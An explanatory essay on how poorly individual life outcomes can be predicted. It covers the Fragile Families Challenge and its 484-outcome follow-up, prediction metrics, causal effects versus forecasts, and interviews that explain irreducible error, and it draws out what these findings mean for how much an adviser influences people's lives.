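# Limits on predicting social outcomes and individual lives, and what they imply for an adviser's influence

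## What does it mean to predict an outcome, and to aim at one?

Sociologists, demographers and computer scientists study how well anyone can predict what will happen to a particular person, or to a particular song, film or post. They use data about many people to build statistical models, then compare the models' predictions with what happened. The predictions have mostly been poor. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams tried to predict how American children and their households would be doing when the children were 15. None came very close, according to *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020). In MusicLab, an experimental music market on the web, the same song could be a hit with one group of listeners and a flop with another.

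These results matter to anyone who gives advice, whether a teacher, a doctor or an AI chatbot that people ask about jobs and marriages. Advice changes what people do, and with it how their lives turn out. Predicting an outcome is a different task from predicting how an action will affect that outcome. So even if nobody can predict how a life will turn out, it doesn't follow that nobody can choose it, or that an adviser's influence, however large, has no particular direction.

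### Scoring predictions on unseen cases

A flexible model can fit almost any set of known cases. Given thousands of facts about each of a few thousand families, it will pick up coincidences. For example, the four children in the data who had moved house twice and disliked their teacher might all have got good grades. Statisticians call fitting such coincidences overfitting, and it doesn't help predict the next child's grades. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which ordinary regression estimates a weight of 1, give or take 0.001, for one variable and 4, give or take 10, for another. Using the 4 fits the known cases best, but a forecaster would do better to shrink it, perhaps to zero, because the estimate is mostly noise.

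Researchers therefore score a model on holdout data, which are cases they keep from the model's builders and use only for scoring. They also need separate data when they choose among many models, because the best one may have scored well by luck. If a thousand people each guess ten coin tosses, somebody will probably get all ten right, but her eleventh guess is still no better than chance. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome they studied, so they picked the best model on one part of their data and scored it on another.

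For an outcome that comes as a quantity, such as a grade average, the usual score is R²:

R² = 1 − (the model's total squared error) ÷ (the total squared error from predicting the average for everyone)

The average comes from the training cases, and both errors come from the holdout cases. A perfect model scores 1. A model that does only as well as predicting the average for every case scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0.

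R² is easy to misread because it is based on squared errors. Most people care about the typical size of a miss, which is the square root of the average squared error. An R² of 0.2 means the squared error is 20 percent lower than it would be if we predicted the average for everyone. That multiplies the typical miss by the square root of 0.8, which shrinks it by about 11 percent. An R² of 0.05 shrinks it by about 2.5 percent. If predicting the average for everyone misses by 10 points on a 100-point test, a model with an R² of 0.2 misses by about 8.9 points, and one with an R² of 0.05 misses by about 9.7. To halve the miss, a model would need an R² of 0.75.

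### Scoring yes-or-no predictions

Some outcomes, such as a birth, an eviction or a layoff, either happen or don't. When such an event is uncommon, the share of correct predictions is a poor measure of a model. If 100 people out of 1,000 have a child in some period, a model that predicts "no" for everyone is right 90 percent of the time but identifies none of the 100 who had a child.

Two other numbers do better. Precision is the share of flagged cases that were right, and recall is the share of true cases that the model flagged. Say the model flags 120 of the 1,000 people, and 60 of those 120 go on to have a child. Precision is 60 out of 120, or 0.5. Recall is 60 out of the 100 who had a child, or 0.6. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

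F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 0.55

F1 uses the harmonic mean because it stays close to the worse of the two numbers. A model that flags all 1,000 people has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.1. An ordinary average would give it 0.55, the same as the more selective model, but its F1 is 0.18.

These invented figures are close to real ones. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model built on Dutch population registers had a precision of 55 percent and a recall of 64 percent, for an F1 of 0.59.

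F1 scores from different studies can differ for reasons other than the quality of the models. Most models output a probability, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which a case counts as flagged. A lower cut-off catches more true cases but raises more false alarms, and several teams in the Dutch study tuned theirs to get the best F1 they could. The score also depends on how common the event is. If the model from the worked example were applied to a population where 200 people in 1,000 have a child, and it still caught 60 percent of them and wrongly flagged 1 in 15 of everyone else, it would make 120 right flags and about 53 wrong ones. Precision would rise to 0.69 and F1 to 0.64, even though the model had not improved.

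### Benchmark models and skill

A high score can be unimpressive if the outcome was easy to predict. To check for this, researchers compare a complex model with a deliberately simple one, called a benchmark. The complex model's skill is how much better it predicts than the benchmark, which Cantrell and colleagues define as its R² minus the benchmark's. They take the idea from weather forecasting, where a forecaster has to beat rules such as "tomorrow will be like today", not just a coin toss.

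A model's measured skill depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. The study's best model for a teenager's height at 15, using data from birth to age 9, had an R² of 0.62. The benchmark, which used only the child's sex, had an R² of 0.33, so the complex model's skill was 0.29, unusually high for the study. Adding the child's height percentile at age 9 to the benchmark raised its R² to 0.62 as well, so nearly all of the complex model's advantage came from the fact that tall nine-year-olds tend to become tall fifteen-year-olds.

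A low score alone is not enough to tell whether the model missed the best rule that its data allow or the data leave error that no rule could remove.

### This person, this group, this action

All these scores measure how well a model predicts what will happen to a particular person. This is easy to confuse with predicting the average outcome in a group, which is often far easier. Imagine 1,000 people who each have a 15 percent chance, independently, of having a child in the next three years. The total will fall between about 128 and 172 nineteen times out of twenty. The best guess for each person is "no", but it will be wrong for about 150 of them, and nobody could have identified them in advance. A model that assigns everyone a 15 percent chance is exactly right about the group but has an R² of 0. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that when predictions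 influence the events they are about, they can also match the rates of outcomes exactly and explain none of the variation between people.

Groups are not always easy, though. Chance cancels out across people only where it strikes them separately, and a recession does not.

The third question is what difference an action would make. *A Second Chance to Get Causal Inference Right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2019) classes this as a separate task from prediction, using heart failure as an example. An algorithm might predict very accurately which patients will die within five years without showing how to keep them alive. A past hospital stay may be one of its best predictors, but that does not mean hospitals should stop admitting people. *Everything Is Prediction* points out that some variables predict an outcome well because they are consequences of it. For example, a person who sends out dozens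 of job applications is probably out of work, but sending fewer would not get her a job.

Statisticians define a treatment effect by comparing two possible futures for the same person. In the standard notation, set out in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), Y(1) is the outcome if the action is taken, Y(0) is the outcome if it is not, and the effect is Y(1) − Y(0). A student either sees the adviser or doesn't, so no dataset contains both outcomes, and holdout data cannot establish what the advice did for that particular student. Researchers can, however, estimate an average. If they decide by lot who gets the advice, the two groups otherwise differ only by chance, and the difference between their average outcomes estimates the average treatment effect. They can do the same within a subgroup, such as first-generation students,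 to estimate the average effect for that subgroup.

The average effect of an intervention can be well established even when individual outcomes are very hard to predict. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which an advising programme that drew on student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. Suppose, for simplicity, that half the students got the advising and that it raised their graduation rate from 50 to 57 percent. That would mean 70 more graduates for every thousand students advised, a gain most universities would welcome. Yet a model that knew only who got the advising would predict individual graduations with an R² of about 0.005, which is negligible by the standards of the prediction contests.

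The kind of knowledge an adviser needs depends on the decision. Kleinberg and colleagues contrast a person who sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella with a policymaker who faces a drought and considers paying for a rain dance. The umbrella decision needs only a forecast, since umbrellas don't affect rain. The rain dance is worth the money only if dancing causes rain. Advice about people's lives usually involves both kinds of decision. "Build up your savings, your firm looks shaky" relies on a forecast, like the umbrella decision. "Retrain as a nurse and you'll be safer" is closer to the rain dance, because whether it is good advice depends on what retraining does for people like the person asking.

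### Influence and steering

Suppose a careers adviser mentions to a student that a hospital across town is hiring laboratory assistants. He applies, mostly because the bus stops outside. At the hospital he meets a visiting engineer, and they start a company together. Ten years later he is living in another country with a family he would not otherwise have had. The adviser's remark greatly changed his life, but she neither foresaw nor chose that change.

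Influence here means any difference an action makes to an outcome, whether or not anyone meant it. Steering means choosing an action for the particular outcome one expects from it. The adviser had an enormous influence on where the student lives, but she steered only a little, and towards a much nearer outcome. She wanted him to have a job by the summer.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test for whether someone is aiming at an outcome, which is whether she would have acted differently had she known that her action would have a different effect. A rock that happens to block a pipe fails the test, because it would sit there just the same if the pipe were too wide for it to block. The adviser would not have mentioned the hospital had she known it had stopped hiring, so she was aiming at the job. The engineer, the company and the emigration played no part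 in her choice. An ordinary thermostat fails the test, because it would keep doing the same thing if someone swapped the heater for a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently had they known about the swap, so the aim is theirs.

Steering toward an outcome does not require certainty about reaching it. Kenton and colleagues describe a mouse on ice that chooses to go left or right but slips the other way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten, so the mouse has a 70 percent chance of getting it if it chooses right and 30 percent if it chooses left. It cannot know where it will end up on any given try, but it can still aim rather well if it knows which choice improves its odds by enough to matter.

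A forecast can also be an action, because it can change the outcome it predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, point out that when a platform displays a video prominently because it predicts that a visitor will like it, the visitor becomes more likely to watch it. A model can score well either by learning what people want or by steering them towards what it predicted. A forecast can also prompt action that prevents the predicted outcome. In an example from *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022), a school district uses predictions to find pupils at high risk of not graduating and gives them help. If the help works, the pupils graduate and the predictions appear wrong.

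In principle, therefore, someone can be good at predicting an outcome and bad at aiming at it, or the reverse. It is harder to say how far this holds in people's lives. The mouse has one step to take and knows the odds, whereas an adviser speaks once, to a person about whom she knows a few facts, and the consequences continue for decades through other people's choices. The effect she intends may be small, or may differ so much from one person to the next that the average is a poor guide. Careful researchers with thousands of facts about each family cannot predict what will become of it. Does it follow that an adviser's aim must be poor too?

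## How well can a child's future be predicted from thousands of survey answers?

How much the poor predictions should worry an adviser depends on how poor they were and what the researchers were trying to predict. In 2017 Matthew Salganik, Ian Lundberg, Alexander Kindel and Sara McLanahan of Princeton University opened the Fragile Families Challenge, a prediction contest. Salganik explained in an interview, *Prediction, Machine Learning, and Individual Lives* (2020), that the aim was to find out how well researchers can predict a person's future from information they already have about that person.

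### Fifteen years of interviews

The contest used the Fragile Families and Child Wellbeing Study, which follows children born in large US cities between 1998 and 2000. According to Princeton Insights' *How predictable are life trajectories?* (2020), the study covers the families of almost 5,000 babies. Most of the parents were unmarried, which put the families at greater risk of splitting up and living in poverty.

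Interviewers questioned the mother and father around the birth and went back when the child was 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. By age 9 they were also talking to the child and the child's teacher. They asked parents about their health, income, relatives and attitudes to marriage, and asked the nine-year-olds about siblings, discipline, school and early delinquency. At ages 3, 5 and 9 they visited the home, where they gave vocabulary and reading tests, measured heights and weights, and made notes on the home and the neighbourhood. Social scientists designed these questions because they thought the answers mattered to how children turn out, whereas tax records and browsing histories exist for other reasons.

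### The contest

When the organisers began planning, the interviewers had collected the age-15 data but nobody outside the study's own team could see them. That gave the organisers a set of real outcomes that no entrant could have looked up. From 1,617 variables they picked six:

- the child's grade point average
- the child's grit, a measure of perseverance
- whether the household had faced eviction
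- the household's material hardship, a scale built from answers about things like hunger and unpaid bills
- whether the child's main caregiver, usually the mother, had lost a job in a layoff
- whether that caregiver had taken part in job training

Entrants received a file on 4,242 families, with 12,942 variables about each, covering the child's life from birth to age 9. The organisers had removed genetic and geographic information to protect the families' privacy. Entrants also received the six outcomes for half the families, as training data. The organisers divided the other half into two sets. They used one to score submissions on a public leaderboard, so that teams could see their results and try again. They kept the other as holdout data, and nobody, including the organisers, knew how any submission scored on it until the contest closed. This guarded against teams adjusting their models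 until they fit only the leaderboard families.

The task was easier than forecasting because teams saw the age-15 outcomes of half the families. A forecaster in 2009, with data on each nine-year-old, would have had no age-15 outcomes from this cohort to learn from. She would have had to study an older cohort and hope that the factors associated with good grades or evictions had not changed. The teams only had to apply patterns from one half of the cohort to the other half, which was interviewed in the same years. If layoffs had surged just before the age-15 interviews, the training data would have included their effects.

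The organisers received 457 applications from 68 institutions, according to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (SPIA, 2020), and 160 teams made valid submissions. Each team could use any method but had to submit its code and an explanation. Salganik and colleagues wanted many teams because a single team might score poorly just by choosing the wrong method, which is a less plausible explanation when 160 teams score poorly.

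### The scores

Salganik and colleagues report that the best R² was 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for grades. It was 0.05 or 0.06 for grit, eviction and job training, and 0.03 for layoffs.

If predicting the average grade for everyone misses by 0.7 of a grade point, the best submission misses by 0.63.

If a model predicts a yes-or-no outcome such as eviction and its probabilities are well calibrated, about 10 percent of the families it gives a 10 percent chance of eviction do face eviction. The R² of such a model also equals the average probability it gave the families who faced eviction minus the average it gave everyone else. An R² of 0.05 therefore means a gap of five percentage points. If 6 percent of families face eviction, the model would have given those families an average chance of about 11 percent and the rest about 6 percent. A landlord's insurer might pay for such predictions,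 but they don't justify telling a particular mother that she will lose her home.

If anything, the scores are slightly too high, because the organisers used the same holdout families to pick the best of the 160 submissions and to score it, though they think the effect is small. The ranking was unstable. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), a philosophical analysis of what such contests can establish, reports that when the organisers resampled the holdout families at random, the winner for grades changed more than half the time.

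The organisers also built a benchmark model with only four variables, chosen by an expert in the field. Three described the mother at the child's birth: her race or ethnicity, her marital status and her education. The fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, when the child was 9. This model did only slightly worse than the best submissions and better than many of the others. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, goes further and describes the winning model as predicting little more than the average. That description is fair for four of the outcomes but slightly understates how well the model predicted hardship and grades.

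The extra 12,938 variables helped so little partly because the teams had only about 2,100 families to learn from. Even if none of the 12,942 variables were related to eviction, about 650 would pass the usual 5 percent test of statistical significance by chance. An algorithm has to separate the real patterns from the accidental ones, while an expert who picks four variables in advance mostly avoids this problem.

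### Everyone made the same mistakes

The teams used very different methods but made very similar predictions. For every outcome, the two submissions that disagreed most were closer to each other than the best submission was to the truth. Averaging the submissions barely improved the predictions. Averaging often helps because different forecasters' errors offset each other, but here the errors were all in the same direction.

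The teams' predictions agreed partly because a model with little useful information does best by keeping its predictions near the average. When a well-calibrated model has an R² of 0.2, the variance of its predictions is only a fifth of the variance of the actual outcomes. Two such models will therefore make fairly similar predictions even if they rely on quite different variables. So the agreement doesn't prove that the teams all found the same pattern, though it does suggest that none found a much better one.

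The teams also missed the same families. Every team predicted many families accurately and got a few badly wrong, and the size of the error varied far more by family than by team. Children with unusually high or low grades were the hardest to predict. For eviction, layoffs and job training, the large errors were for the families who experienced the event.

Any outcome that is hard to predict would produce much the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't show that these families were peculiar. If every team predicts a grade average of about 2.9 for nearly everyone, every team will be wrong about a child with a 4.0. *Privacy, ethics, and data access* (2018) describes how the organisers planned to interview families whose outcomes the models had predicted badly, hoping to learn what the data had left out.

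### Hundreds of papers and no accurate prediction

Researchers could not use the Fragile Families data to predict with much accuracy how a given child would do, even though they had published more than 750 journal articles using it by early 2020. Most people would take that many articles to mean that social scientists understood something about these children's lives. Salganik and colleagues offer three ways to reconcile that apparent understanding with the poor predictions.

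If we measure understanding by the ability to predict, social scientists understand child development rather poorly. Some researchers think an explanation that predicts nothing isn't worth much.

We could also argue that prediction is the wrong test of understanding, which can come from careful description or from estimates of cause and effect. The paper's example is the gap in wealth between black and white Americans, which researchers can measure well and learn a lot from without being able to predict how rich any particular person is. Researchers can likewise estimate an average effect without being able to predict each person's outcome, as in the Georgia State advising trial in the previous section.

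This defence shows that many of the 750 papers aren't refuted by poor prediction, but they could still be wrong. Researchers who use survey data often try to work out causes without random assignment, so they have to assume that they have accounted for everything else that differs between, say, married and unmarried parents. The Challenge didn't test those assumptions. *Privacy, ethics, and data access* mentions that the later interviews might help to check them.

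Finally, the existing understanding could be correct but incomplete, because sociologists had no theory of why children's lives should be hard to predict. By contrast, meteorologists can explain why small errors in today's measurements ruin a forecast for the week after next, and financial economists argue that share prices are hard to predict because investors trade on any pattern they notice, which removes it.

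This last proposal seems the most useful of the three, and it is compatible with the defence of description and causal research. But a theory that lives are unpredictable, with no further detail, would be consistent with any failed prediction. A good theory would have to specify which outcomes are harder to predict than others and by how much, and six outcomes are too few to test such a theory.

### From six outcomes to 484

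Cantrell and colleagues, who include Salganik, returned to the same study in October 2026 with a much longer list of outcomes. They started with 1,616 variables from the age-15 interviews, added 41 composite scales and two outcomes from the Challenge, and removed 1,175 that would have been hard to interpret. Several hundred of the removed variables came from questions that only some people had to answer, which is why layoffs were excluded. The remaining 484 outcomes range from household income to whether the teenager eats breakfast and whether the home was dark inside when the interviewer visited.

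For each outcome, the researchers tried 17 kinds of model, including regressions, decision trees and neural networks. They gave each between 1 and 50 of the variables most strongly associated with the outcome and tried many settings, producing up to 15,160 models per outcome. Because an automated procedure might do worse than a team that spends months on one outcome, they compared their results with the Challenge's on the five outcomes the two had in common. The Challenge's best scores were slightly higher on four of the five, but all five fell within the new study's margins of error. For grades, the new score was 0.17 and the Challenge's was 0.19.

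Across all 484 outcomes, the median R² was 0.03. For 31 percent of them, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average for everyone. The six outcomes the Challenge's organisers picked were therefore not unusually difficult to predict, and two of them had an R² well above the median.

The benchmark, a regression on the single variable most strongly associated with the outcome, was even simpler than the Challenge's and involved no expert. Median skill over this benchmark was 0.01. Among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35, median skill was 0.06. For 31 percent of outcomes, the one-variable model beat the model the procedure chose, even though it was one of the procedure's options. With so few families, the model that performs best on one part of the data is often not the best on another.

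The following scores come from Cantrell and colleagues.

| Outcome at age 15 | R² of the chosen model | R² from one variable |
|---|---|---|
| Caregiver married to the child's other biological parent | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Height | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Body mass index | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Household income | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Ever suspended or expelled | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Grade point average | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Ever stopped by the police | 0.05 | 0.05 |
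| Repeated a grade since the last interview | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Ever dated anyone | 0.03 | 0.03 |

### What was predictable, and why

Most of the outcomes at the top of the table tend to persist. Heavy nine-year-olds are usually heavy at 15, many married couples stay married, and a household with a good income will probably still have one six years later. One fact captures most of this, so the elaborate models had little to add.

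Height appears to be an exception only because its benchmark, described in the previous section, used the child's sex and left out height at age 9. Tall children tend to stay tall, so height at 9 helps predict height at 15. Sex adds information because boys and girls are about the same height at 9, but after the growth spurt most boys have overtaken most girls by 15. Paediatricians already know that both matter, and together they cover nearly everything that thousands of models could extract from more than 15,000 variables.

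Outcomes that concerned only a parent were easier to predict than those that concerned only the teenager, with a median R² of 0.11 compared with 0.02. This may be partly because interviewers had asked parents the same questions in earlier rounds, while some questions for teenagers, such as those about dating, didn't apply when they were younger. But when the researchers separated the outcomes that had an earlier measurement from those that didn't, parents' outcomes were easier to predict in both groups. Adult lives may be more settled, though the study can't rule out other differences between the two sets of questions.

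Composite scales, which combine many answers, were also somewhat easier to predict than other outcomes, with a median R² of 0.06 against 0.02. A single answer depends partly on the respondent's mood or how she understood the question, and combining answers cancels out some of that noise. All these patterns have many exceptions. If you picked one parent outcome and one teenager outcome at random, the parent's would be more predictable 72 percent of the time.

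The outcomes people worry about tend to be among the harder ones to predict. The best models for teenagers' scores on a depression scale and for how likely they thought they were to graduate from college each had an R² of 0.05. These R² values don't measure whether advice would make a difference.

These numbers are all provisional. The researchers developed their procedure and produced these results using half the sample, 2,121 families, and have not touched the other half. After peer review, they plan to settle every remaining choice and run the procedure once on the untouched half. If the two sets of results are similar, they will run it again on all 4,242 families and publish those scores instead. Holding back half the sample guards against overfitting by the researchers themselves, who can keep adjusting a method until it suits the families they are working with. More training data usually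 improves predictions, so the final scores could be somewhat higher.

### How far the results reach

Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that the Challenge would show that lives are inherently unpredictable only if two conditions held. First, the models would have to be close to the best possible for the variables they had, which takes varied methods and plenty of data. Second, the poor scores would have to reflect chance in the children's lives rather than unrecorded facts or badly measured outcomes. They think the variety of methods was good, but that the sample was small for so many variables and unrecorded facts may well have mattered. When the results came out, McLanahan said that either luck plays a large part in people's lives or social scientists' theories are missing important variables.

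Freiesleben and Zezulka draw a narrower conclusion. They expect that, with the kind of data researchers usually have, predictions of individual lives will beat chance but remain poor, particularly for young people and marginalised groups. That seems about right, though details of the two studies suggest where it might not hold.

Both studies concern one cohort of children in large American cities, whose families were on average poorer and less secure than most. Adolescence is also an unsettled time. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite work by Zheng and Cheng on Americans in their 40s, in which a model predicted hourly wages with an R² of 0.53, although total income and employment remained hard to predict. A careers adviser with middle-aged clients may therefore be able to make better predictions than one who works in a school.

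All six outcomes in the Challenge came from what people told interviewers. If a fifteen-year-old misremembers her grades, no model could have predicted that error, but it still counts against the models in scoring. The six-year gap also matters, since *Patterns, predictions, and actions* suggests that lives may be inherently unpredictable over such a long delay. That leaves open whether they are also unpredictable over a shorter one. Many social service agencies use models that predict only weeks or months ahead, and Cantrell and colleagues expect predictions over such periods to be more accurate because less can happen in the meantime.

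The missing geographic data may have especially hurt predictions of eviction and layoffs, since both depend on local rents and employers. Interviewers' notes on the neighbourhood would have only partly made up for the missing data. Nobody knows how much genetic data would have added.

The tests were easier than real use in one respect, because every model was trained on families from the same cohort and the same years as the families whose outcomes it had to predict. An agency that uses a model on next year's families has to rely on patterns from earlier ones, and those patterns can change.

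Finally, Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods and widely available software of the kind that agencies are likely to use. They left out newer approaches, such as models pretrained on many different tables of data, and say it is an open question how well those would work for these families.

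## Why do predictions of individual lives fail?

In the Fragile Families Challenge, the size of the prediction errors depended far more on the family than on the team's method. Two of the organisers, Ian Lundberg and Matthew Salganik, therefore joined other researchers in talking to 40 of the families. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) describes these conversations and uses them to explain why the predictions were so poor.

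### Choosing and interviewing the families

The researchers focused on grades at age 15. The survey had asked teenagers for their latest grades in English, history, maths and science, which were averaged on a scale from 1 to 4. For each child in the holdout data, the researchers compared this average with the prediction from the contest's most accurate model.

*The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2023), a working paper, describes how the researchers used prediction errors to choose families. In each of three cities, they sorted the children into three equal groups by predicted grades. From each group they took the child who had beaten the prediction by the most, the child who had fallen furthest short, and three others at random from the low, middle and high parts of the remaining range, for a total of 15 families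 per city. They wanted to include some children whose grades the model had predicted well, so that they could compare them with the others. A death in the family, for example, is a poor explanation for bad predictions if it is just as common among children whose grades were predicted well.

Seven of the 45 families did not take part, and the researchers found substitutes for two of them. The 40 families that took part lean slightly towards children who met or beat their predictions.

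Sixteen researchers carried out 114 interviews with 39 young adults and 34 parents or other caregivers. They asked each young person to recall every home and school since first grade, and marked these on a timeline. They also asked what an ordinary school day had been like, who had lived in the house, whether any teacher or coach had made a difference, and what the young person had wanted to be known for at 15. Two researchers attended each interview. The lead interviewer did not know the young person's grades at 15 or how far off the prediction had been, so she could not steer the conversation toward a story that fitted them. The second researcher knew both and asked follow-up questions at the end.

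### Four children the model got wrong

Bella's parents had finished high school, married soon after her birth and held steady jobs. The model predicted a grade average of 3.06, but she reported 1.50, according to slides from a talk by Salganik and Edin (2024), *The unpredictability of life outcomes*. Her father died unexpectedly some time after the age-9 interviews, and her mother became depressed. Nobody was really looking after Bella, who began to struggle at school and eventually dropped out.

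Charles's trouble was much smaller. He attended an online school and usually worked in the dining room, where his parents could see him. During the term the survey happened to ask about, he worked in the basement and often played video games. He reported a grade average of 1.75, against a prediction of 3.15. His mother stopped him from working in the basement, and he says he got As in every later year. If the interviewers had come a year later, the prediction might have been too low.

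Lola got 3.75, higher than the 3.04 the model predicted. Her mother was involved in illegal activities when Lola was young, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning. Her grandparents provided health insurance and an address that let her enrol in a better school, and later converted their basement so that she and her mother could move in. None of this help was in the survey data, although it could have been.

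In the survey at age 9, Hennessey said she was "not very close" to her mother, the most negative of four answers. She told the researchers that her mother ignored her when she needed help, fought with her physically, and sometimes threw her out or called the police. Many children who gave the same survey answer presumably had much milder problems, and the model could not distinguish her from them. It predicted 2.71, and she reported 1.25.

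These explanations are plausible, but nobody can check them. Some children lose a father and keep up their grades, and 40 families are too few to show how often that happens. The young people also knew how their school years had turned out, even if the lead interviewer didn't, so hindsight may have shaped their accounts. The interviews are better evidence of what kinds of things the data missed than of what caused any particular child's grades.

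### Learning error and irreducible error

Four children could have families that gave identical answers to every question up to age 9, and still have grade averages of 2.0, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.0 at age 15. A model that uses only those answers has to give all four the same prediction. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is their mean, 3.0. It misses by 1.0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0, so the average squared error is 0.625. This error is called irreducible because no algorithm can remove it without other data.

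If the model has learned from only a few similar children and predicts 2.6, the average squared error rises to 0.785. The extra 0.16 is learning error, the square of the 0.4 by which the model missed the group's average.

The same split works for any number of groups and any method of prediction, including an expert's judgement:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E(Y | X))²]

Here Y is the child's actual grade average, X is everything recorded about the child, and f(X) is the prediction. E(Y | X) is the true average among all children with the same record, and Var(Y | X) is the variance of their grades around it. The E outside the brackets is an average over children and over the training samples researchers might have drawn. The left side is the expected squared error, the first term on the right is irreducible error, and the second is learning error. There is no third term because,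 among children with the same record, deviations above and below the average cancel out.

Lundberg and colleagues use the four children's stories to illustrate three sources of irreducible error. The important events in Bella's and Charles's lives came after the data ended, so no survey of nine-year-olds could have recorded them. In Lola's case, the relevant facts already existed by then, but nobody recorded them. In Hennessey's case, the survey recorded the right fact too crudely.

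The researchers did not find a few missing questions that would have fixed the predictions, because what mattered to one child rarely seemed to matter to many others. A wealthy family in another state mentored one boy, who had met them through a programme for city children. Another boy's landlord built a gym in the basement because the boy loved fitness. Researchers could add a survey question about landlords, but the answer would be useless for nearly every child.

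### Too few families for so many questions

Learning error comes mainly from having too many variables and too few cases. Teams in the Challenge had 12,942 variables but only 2,121 training families. Eleven yes-or-no questions can sort people into 2,048 groups, which would leave about one training family in each.

This means a good question can make predictions worse. Suppose a large group of children look identical in the data, and their grades have a variance of 0.50. If a model estimates the group's average from 20 of these children in the training data, the expected learning error is 0.50 ÷ 20, or 0.025.

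Then someone adds a question about whether a neighbour helps on school mornings. Half the children say yes, and their grades are 0.2 higher on average. Knowing the answer lowers the irreducible error from 0.50 to 0.49, but the model now has to estimate two averages, each from ten children.

| Training cases | Neighbour question | Irreducible error | Learning error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | No | 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.525 |
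| 20 | Yes | 0.49 | 0.049 | 0.539 |
| 200 | No | 0.50 | 0.0025 | 0.5025 |
| 200 | Yes | 0.49 | 0.0049 | 0.4949 |

Adding the question makes the predictions worse with 20 children but better with 200. "More data" can mean more cases, which reduce learning error but not irreducible error, or more variables, which reduce irreducible error but may increase learning error.

Real methods use data more efficiently than this example. A researcher using regression might assume that a helpful neighbour adds the same amount to every child's grades, and then use all the families to estimate that amount. But Lundberg and colleagues doubt that anyone knows enough about children's lives to choose the right assumptions. Even if an expert cut the list to 1,000 variables and allowed only pairs of them to interact, the model would still have 500,500 numbers to estimate from those 2,121 families.

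That calculation doesn't prove that machine learning must fail. If a few of the variables were strongly related to grades and the rest hardly mattered, standard methods could probably find them among thousands. But no team in the Challenge found such variables.

The interviews don't show how much of the error was of each kind. The best model for grades left 81 percent of the squared error unexplained, and nobody has worked out how much of that error a model could remove by learning better from the same answers. If most of it is learning error, an agency should spend its money collecting the same facts about more people. Otherwise it should ask different questions, or ask the same ones again closer to the outcome.

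### Interactions and rare events

*Why life outcomes are hard to predict* (Liou, Bailey and colleagues, 2023) starts from the psychologist Kurt Lewin's idea that what happens to people depends on both the person and the environment. Some of its reasons for poor prediction overlap with what the interviews found, such as that people and their circumstances keep changing. It also emphasises that person and environment interact in complex ways. A strict teacher might steady one pupil and discourage another, so her average effect could be close to zero even though she made a large difference to both. A model would have to learn which pupils respond in which way, and that takes many more cases than learning a single average.

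They also point to outcomes that are rare or vary little. Suppose 60 families in 1,000 face eviction, and the best possible rule picks out 100 families, of whom 30 face it. The other 30 evictions are spread among the remaining 900 families. Finding a group with nine times the risk of everyone else would be a remarkable discovery, yet the rule's R² is only 0.11, because 70 of the 100 families it picks out don't face eviction and it misses half of those who do. When an outcome varies little, predicting the average for everyone is already fairly accurate, and much of the small remaining error may be measurement noise.

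*Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review of research on prediction in many fields, also lists sparse and noisy outcomes among the reasons for the Challenge's low scores. So a low R² for eviction is weaker evidence of ignorance than the same R² for grades would be, although the family still doesn't know whether it will be evicted.

### Is any of the error irreducible for good?

The science magazine Nautilus wrote that the interviews point to "a fundamental limit on our ability to foretell the complexities of life". Yan and Rahal (2024) object to this sort of conclusion in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, arguing that error is irreducible only relative to a particular set of measured variables. If researchers measure something new, some of the error that looked irreducible may disappear. A study therefore can't show that lives are unpredictable as such, only that its own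 data and methods predict them badly.

They split the error in a prediction into four parts:

error = error from measured inputs + error from the measured outcome + error from the model + chance

The first part of the error comes from facts that researchers didn't record or recorded badly, as with Lola and Hennessey. The second arises when the recorded outcome differs from what researchers meant to measure, as when a teenager misremembers her grades. The third arises when the model hasn't found the true relationship between inputs and outcome, perhaps because it was trained on too few cases. Yan and Rahal call these three parts epistemic, meaning that more knowledge could in principle remove them. Only the fourth part, which they call aleatoric error, is permanent.

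This formula differs from the two-part one mainly in that it divides irreducible error. The two-part formula treats both Lola's helpful neighbour and a genuine coin toss as irreducible, whereas Yan and Rahal count the neighbour as measurement error and only the coin toss as chance.

The amount of chance also depends on the outcome being predicted. Yan and Rahal point out that it is easier to predict how a person will vote at the next election than at the third election from now, and that predicting whether someone will have a child is a different problem from predicting when. Charles's grades in one term, for example, depended on where he was sitting, but averaging them over several years would have mostly removed that effect.

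If researchers removed all three kinds of epistemic error, they would reach the predictive ceiling. Yan and Rahal trace this term to Garip's *What failure to predict life outcomes can teach us* (2020), a short commentary published alongside the Challenge's results. They argue that nobody can tell how far below the ceiling a study is, because nobody knows what data people will be able to collect or what algorithms they will have. Some researchers have estimated the ceiling for births, but any such estimate depends on assumptions about how chance works.

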